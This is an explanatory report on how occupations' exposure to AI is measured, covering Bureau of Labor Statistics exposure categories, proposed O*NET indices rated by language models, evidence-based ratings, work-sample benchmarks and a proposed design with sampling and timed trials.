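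The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published preliminary third-wave data for 2025 in its *Occupational Requirements Survey* database. Collection continues in 2026, and the bureau plans three more years of it, ending in mid-2029. But the Social Security Administration has not fully switched to the new data, and must first revise its regulations, internal policies and computer systems. It once expected to switch in 2020, but in February 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agency had no clear plan or target date, according to Government Executive (2025).

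This history suggests that a new measure could take years to build and adopt. The first results appeared about seven years after the 2012 agreement, and the agency has still not put the data fully to use. Exposure research has a similar problem. Lund and colleagues find that policy studies keep using the 2023 scores, while mostly researchers use the newer methods. Better data may therefore change few decisions unless someone also changes the rules or habits that keep the old data in use.

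The survey also isn't designed to track change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against comparing its estimates with those from earlier releases. That restriction would be a much bigger problem for an exposure measure, because people want to know how exposure is changing.

The cost is easier to justify for disability decisions than for most uses of exposure scores, because few decisions involving as much money depend on those scores yet. *The physical exertion requirements of unskilled work*, which uses the survey to count unskilled workers by the exertion their jobs require, reports that the disability programs pay about $14 billion a month to 10.6 million people aged 18 to 64. The whole project has cost less than one day of those benefits.

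### The Bureau's AI exposure categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes its own classification of AI exposure. It earlier used published scores to choose which occupations to study more closely for its employment projections. Its slides show that it started with Felten's index and later used Eloundou's scores.

On August 27, 2026, the bureau rated occupations' exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. TechInformed reports that the bureau combined five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do by comparing its capabilities with occupations' tasks or abilities, and two come from records of Claude and Copilot use. The top category has 206 occupations, about a quarter of the roughly 800 for which the bureau makes projections.

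*Employment Projections* (2026), a news release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, presents the categories as a way to compare occupations. The bureau warns against reading them as forecasts of employment, wages, productivity, adoption or the replacement of workers, and the categories don't distinguish between AI that takes over work and AI that helps people do it. For example, customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high category, but in projections published the same day, the bureau expects employment to fall by 5% for the representatives and grow by nearly 4% for the developers.

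Stating the intended use and its limits this plainly improves on most published indices. But like the Yale composite, the measure's categories keep any error that their sources share. Both sets of usage records depend on O*NET's categories, and the other three sources also start from tasks or abilities, so a gap in O*NET probably affects most of the five. The measure's categories also can't show whether exposure is rising across the economy, because the ranking would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every occupation.

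Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, reports two more limits that the bureau acknowledges. Most of the sources concern language models, so the categories provide little information about robots. The sources also generally treat each task as independent. A plumbing firm, for example, may save office time with software that prepares quotes and books visits, and still need as many plumbers.

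### Sixteen indices for O*NET

The O*NET Center may build its own measures. In their June 2026 review, Putka and colleagues proposed 16 indices for it to consider:

| What the indices cover | Number | What the raters would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill | 4 | Whether AI has the level of knowledge or skill an occupation requires, and whether the software and other skills it uses are related to AI |
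| Task performance | 4 | Whether AI can automate or assist with each task, and with the occupation's tasks taken together |
| Contextual performance | 4 | The same questions for behavior such as mentoring new colleagues |
| Overall performance | 4 | The same questions for the whole occupation and for single job advertisements |

Twelve of the indices come in pairs, one for automation, where AI acts without a person's approval, and one for assistance, where a person remains responsible for the decisions. Eloundou's rubric merges the two, so separating them would help anyone interested in job losses.

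Rating whole occupations as well as single tasks also allows a useful comparison. If raters judged that AI could automate 70% of a plumber's tasks taken one at a time but very little of the job as a whole, the gap would suggest that the tasks depend on one another. But the gap could also arise because raters find it harder to imagine a machine replacing a plumber than writing a quote.

#### Why the raters would be language models

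Several language models would do the rating, each more than once. Putka and colleagues argue that few people can do this rating well. A cardiologist knows the job but perhaps not what current AI can do, and an AI researcher has the opposite problem. A language model can have information about both the job and AI, and it can rate hundreds of occupations cheaply.

The argument about cost is strong, but the one about knowledge is weaker. A model's training data may include a great deal about cardiology but no record of how long a particular calculation takes in a typical hospital. Few people have written such things down, and O*NET doesn't contain them. The reviewers' plan would give the models clearer instructions, but not this information.

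Using several models is much more valuable than running one model many times. Suppose that 75% of the variation in a single rating is real, 20% is specific to the model and 5% changes from run to run, which is roughly what the British experiment with nine raters found. With M models and R runs each, the error left in the average is

error = 0.20 / M + 0.05 / (M × R)

Fifteen runs of one model leave an error of about 0.20, so the reliability is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.20), or 0.79. Five runs of each of three models cost about the same and leave an error of 0.07, for a reliability of 0.91. Neither figure accounts for mistakes that all the models make.

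#### The evaluation plan

The reviewers would first measure how much ratings differ between models and between runs. Then, before looking at the results, they would write down which indices should agree with each other, with published indices and, in some cases, with experts. For example, two measures of task automation made in different ways should correlate more strongly than a measure of task automation and a measure of contextual automation made in the same way. If all 16 indices correlated with each other at 0.95, they would probably all reflect a single general impression of each occupation.

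This test could reveal the kind of overlap with cognitive work that Rai found in existing indices. But it mostly compares ratings with other ratings, and the plan includes no timed work, so it couldn't show whether AI saves as much time as the raters think.

The indices of contextual performance have the least support. O*NET doesn't list helpful behaviors for each occupation, so language models would write the list and then rate it. Workers should at least check the list before the models rate it, as they check O*NET's task statements when rating them.

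The reviewers also concede that they haven't worked out how users should combine the indices to make a decision. Their proposals for keeping the data current are more complete. The center could rerun the prompts whenever O*NET or AI changes, test any replacement model before using it, and show how each occupation's results change each quarter.

### Ratings based on cited evidence

In a May 2026 position paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argue that policymakers shouldn't rely on a language model's unaided judgment. They propose three standards. Raters should work from outside evidence about what AI can do, others should be able to inspect the evidence and the reasoning, and researchers should repeat the ratings as AI changes.

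They built an earlier, smaller version of their seven-model index, with three open-weight models, to show that this is feasible. In both versions, each model reads news and research passages and facts about working conditions before it rates a task. One program finds the passages by combining the task, its job description and related work activities into a search query and looking for text with similar meaning or wording. A second program keeps the most relevant results.

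The ratings were much more stable with the evidence. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the class of more than 20% of tasks (about 3,800) without the evidence, and fewer than 1.6% (about 300) with it. This stability is only weak support for the ratings' accuracy, since a model that reads the same passages each time will tend to give the same answer.

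Mouchel and colleagues therefore also checked which ratings people preferred. Five annotators looked at 200 tasks on which the two methods disagreed, without seeing the models' reasons. The majority chose the rating based on evidence in 70% of cases and the other rating in 24%. This is only modest support for the method, because the annotators were the researchers and members of their group, and they agreed with one another only moderately (0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Experienced workers from the occupations concerned would have been better judges.

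The comparison with Claude use is weaker support. Ratings based on evidence correlated more strongly with observed exposure, by 3.5% to 9.2% depending on the model. They were also lower on average, which brought them closer to actual use. Mouchel and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as inflated, but low use doesn't mean low exposure. Even a correct index would show a gap between exposure and use, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the ratings are more accurate.

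News articles may repeat companies' optimistic claims, and they seldom cover physical or little-discussed jobs, so the models still rely mostly on their own judgment for those jobs. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend replacing the four exposure classes with continuous measures that separate direct time savings, the need for added software and the risk of poor quality.

### Work samples instead of task statements

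Another approach is to have AI do the work and judge the results. GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, does this for professional work products such as reports and spreadsheets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its first result, that AI systems could match or outperform up to 47% of industry professionals. The Remote Labor Index (2025) uses real remote-work projects. Lund and colleagues report that at publication, the best AI agents completed 2.5% of them acceptably.

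Both scores are from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores are a baseline rather than a measure of current AI. Two teams tested AI on paid professional work in the same year, and one result was almost 20 times the other, so the choice of work samples and the standard for success evidently matter at least as much as the choices behind a rubric.

A work sample settles several things that a rater otherwise has to guess, including what materials the worker starts with and what counts as good enough. But these benchmarks measure whether AI can produce the result, while most exposure scores are about the time a worker saves. A simple model connects the two. Suppose a worker needs T minutes to do a task alone and c minutes to brief the AI and check its output. The output is usable with probability p, and otherwise the worker starts again. Then

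expected time = c + (1 − p) × T

share of time saved = p − c / T

If briefing and checking take 12 minutes of a one-hour task, and the worker redoes failed tasks from scratch, AI halves the time only when at least 70% of its outputs are usable. At 47%, the worker saves 27% of the time, which would meet a 25% threshold but not a 50% one. At 2.5%, the task takes about 18% longer with AI. This calculation underestimates the savings when a failed draft still contains useful parts, and overestimates them when the worker doesn't notice the failure.

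Work samples also take a lot of labor, because someone has to collect the materials, do the tasks and judge the results. They are therefore a poor replacement for O*NET's 18,796 tasks, but a good way to check ratings of a small sample.

### A specification

A measure built for the purpose could combine these designs. Each requirement below answers a fault that researchers have already demonstrated:

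| Requirement | Fault in current indices |
|---|---|
| A stated meaning of exposure and a stated use | Raters seem to mix time saved, automation and job loss |
| Task records with duration, inputs, required quality and links to other tasks | Researchers have to estimate time from frequency, and raters have to guess the quality |
| A representative sample of workers | O*NET's survey reaches fewer than one in five of the workers it aims for |
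| Results that show variation within occupations | US workers said they did only 4.7 of the ten activities listed for their occupation |
| Several raters who together know the job and AI | Changing the model that did the rating changed average exposure 3.6-fold |
| Timed trials on a sample of tasks | Agreement between raters can't reveal a mistake they all make |
| Dated releases | Studies in 2026 still use scores that describe the AI of 2023 |
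| Published alternatives | Changing the integration weight moved the highly exposed share of workers from about 4% to about 57% |

#### Starting from a decision

Designers should write down the decision the measure will inform before they write any questions. Social Security's staff had a legal test to apply, so they knew they needed data on pounds lifted and hours spent standing. The agency and the university that need different integration weights also need different data. The agency would need to know how many minutes a week existing tools save, and for how many people in each occupation, while the university would need estimates of which tools companies are likely to build.

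#### What a task record would contain

Task records would replace one-sentence statements. Here is an invented record for one of the farm labor contractors' tasks, paying wages:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who does it | 80% of contractors |
| How often | Weekly for most, daily for some |
| Time each occasion takes | Typically 90 minutes, and between 45 and 180 for the middle half of contractors |
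| Inputs and tools | Time sheets, piecework counts, a spreadsheet or payroll service |
| Required quality | Every payment correct and on time, with legal penalties for errors |
| Depends on | A supervisor's record of who worked |
| Needed for | Tax filings and the next day's recruitment |

A rater with this record no longer has to imagine the task. The last two fields also show where time savings might be lost, for example if payroll software has to wait for the supervisors' records.

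#### Sampling workers

Workers would have to supply most of these details. Employers answer the disability survey, and they can probably say what a job requires, but they are less likely to know how long each task takes or how workers divide their day.

Showing variation within an occupation requires surveying many more workers than estimating an average does. With 60 respondents, an estimate that half of an occupation's workers are highly exposed has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 400 respondents. For the 200 largest occupations, that means 80,000 people, more than four times as many as O*NET expected to survey between 2024 and 2027. For small occupations, publishing a wide range or pooling data from similar jobs would be more sensible than leaving them out, which the first wave of the disability survey had to do.

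#### Raters and trials

Experienced workers and language models could both rate the records. The workers should first try a current AI tool on their own tasks, which would fill the gap in knowledge that Putka and colleagues identified. The models' prompts should include the records and evidence about AI, as Mouchel and colleagues propose.

Timed trials of work with and without an AI tool, like those suggested earlier for testing raters, would show whether the ratings are right, but they would need many participants. If times vary by about 50% between workers and AI halves the time, a 50-worker trial of one task would give a confidence interval of about 34% to 62% for the time saving. Testing every O*NET task this way would take about 940,000 participants.

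A random sample of tasks is enough to correct a national average:

corrected average = average rating of all tasks − average overestimate in the trials

Suppose the raters expect AI to save 35% of the time on average, and trials of 300 randomly chosen tasks show that they overestimate by 8 points. The corrected average is 27%. If individual ratings are typically off by 30 points, the margin of error is about 3.5 points with 50 workers per task and just under 4 points with 10. Many small trials are much better than a few large ones for estimating the average, and 3,000 participants would be enough.

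Researchers could use the 300 trials to find which kinds of task the raters get wrong. If ratings of supervisory work were much too high, for example, they could adjust the ratings of similar tasks and widen the stated margin of error. They could not use the trials to correct each occupation's score individually, since most occupations would have no task in the sample.

#### Dated releases and alternatives

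Each release should show why the scores have changed. They can change because workers' tasks have changed, because AI has improved, or because a new model has done the rating. To separate these causes, researchers have to rate some of the same tasks more than once:

| Task list | Description of AI | Raters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 0.30 |
| Old | Old | New | 0.34 |
| Old | New | New | 0.41 |
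| New | New | New | 0.40 |

In this invented example, the published score rises by 0.10. The new raters account for 0.04 of the rise and better AI for 0.07, while changes in the task list lower the score by 0.01. Comparing only the two published scores would overstate the progress of AI. The separation would be imperfect, because information about recent AI may still affect the new models' ratings even when researchers ask them to ignore it.

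The releases should include estimated minutes saved for each task, with and without added software, so that users can choose their own threshold and integration weight. The publisher should still recommend one version for each stated use, because publishing many equally official results would let people choose the one they like.

### A new instrument or a repaired O*NET

Building all of this from scratch would repeat the most expensive part of the disability project. A new survey would also need years of testing. Before the third wave of the disability survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had to test changes to questions it had already been using for years. The new survey's results would be harder to compare with existing data unless it kept the occupation codes that connect O*NET to data on jobs and wages.

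Only some of the information in a purpose-built measure would go out of date quickly. The time it takes to pay a crew by hand probably changes slowly, while the time AI could save may change in months. Researchers could therefore survey workers every few years and repeat the ratings and a small set of trials every quarter or two. Until the survey covered an occupation, they could use the existing O*NET task statements for it.

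The case for repairing O*NET is stronger for AI exposure measures than it was for disability decisions. Social Security needed narrower job categories and data on particular movements and the limits of what a job demands, which conflicted with how O*NET describes work. An exposure measure mostly needs more information about tasks that O*NET already lists. Cooperation should also be easier, because the O*NET Center itself commissioned the proposals for AI indices, whereas the Labor Department and Social Security seemed to have given up on a shared system by 2010.

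The most useful repair would be to ask workers how long each task took the last time they did it. About 60 people already rate each occupation's tasks, so if each of them answered for a quarter of the list, every task would get about 15 answers. Even if workers' times for the same task typically differed by a factor of nearly three, 15 answers would place the typical duration within a factor of about 1.7. That is too rough to rank two similar tasks but much better than assuming that every task takes equally long. The questionnaires are already long and fewer people are answering them, so the program would have to drop some other questions. The redundant items that the 2010 panel identified are an obvious place to start.

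Repair has limits, because sixty respondents can't show how exposure varies within an occupation and a questionnaire can't replace timed trials. It would make sense to pay for larger samples and trials first in big occupations where raters disagree most, such as supervisors. A government that gave or denied people money based on their exposure would need those data for every occupation the rule covered, and a way for workers to show that their job differs from the average.
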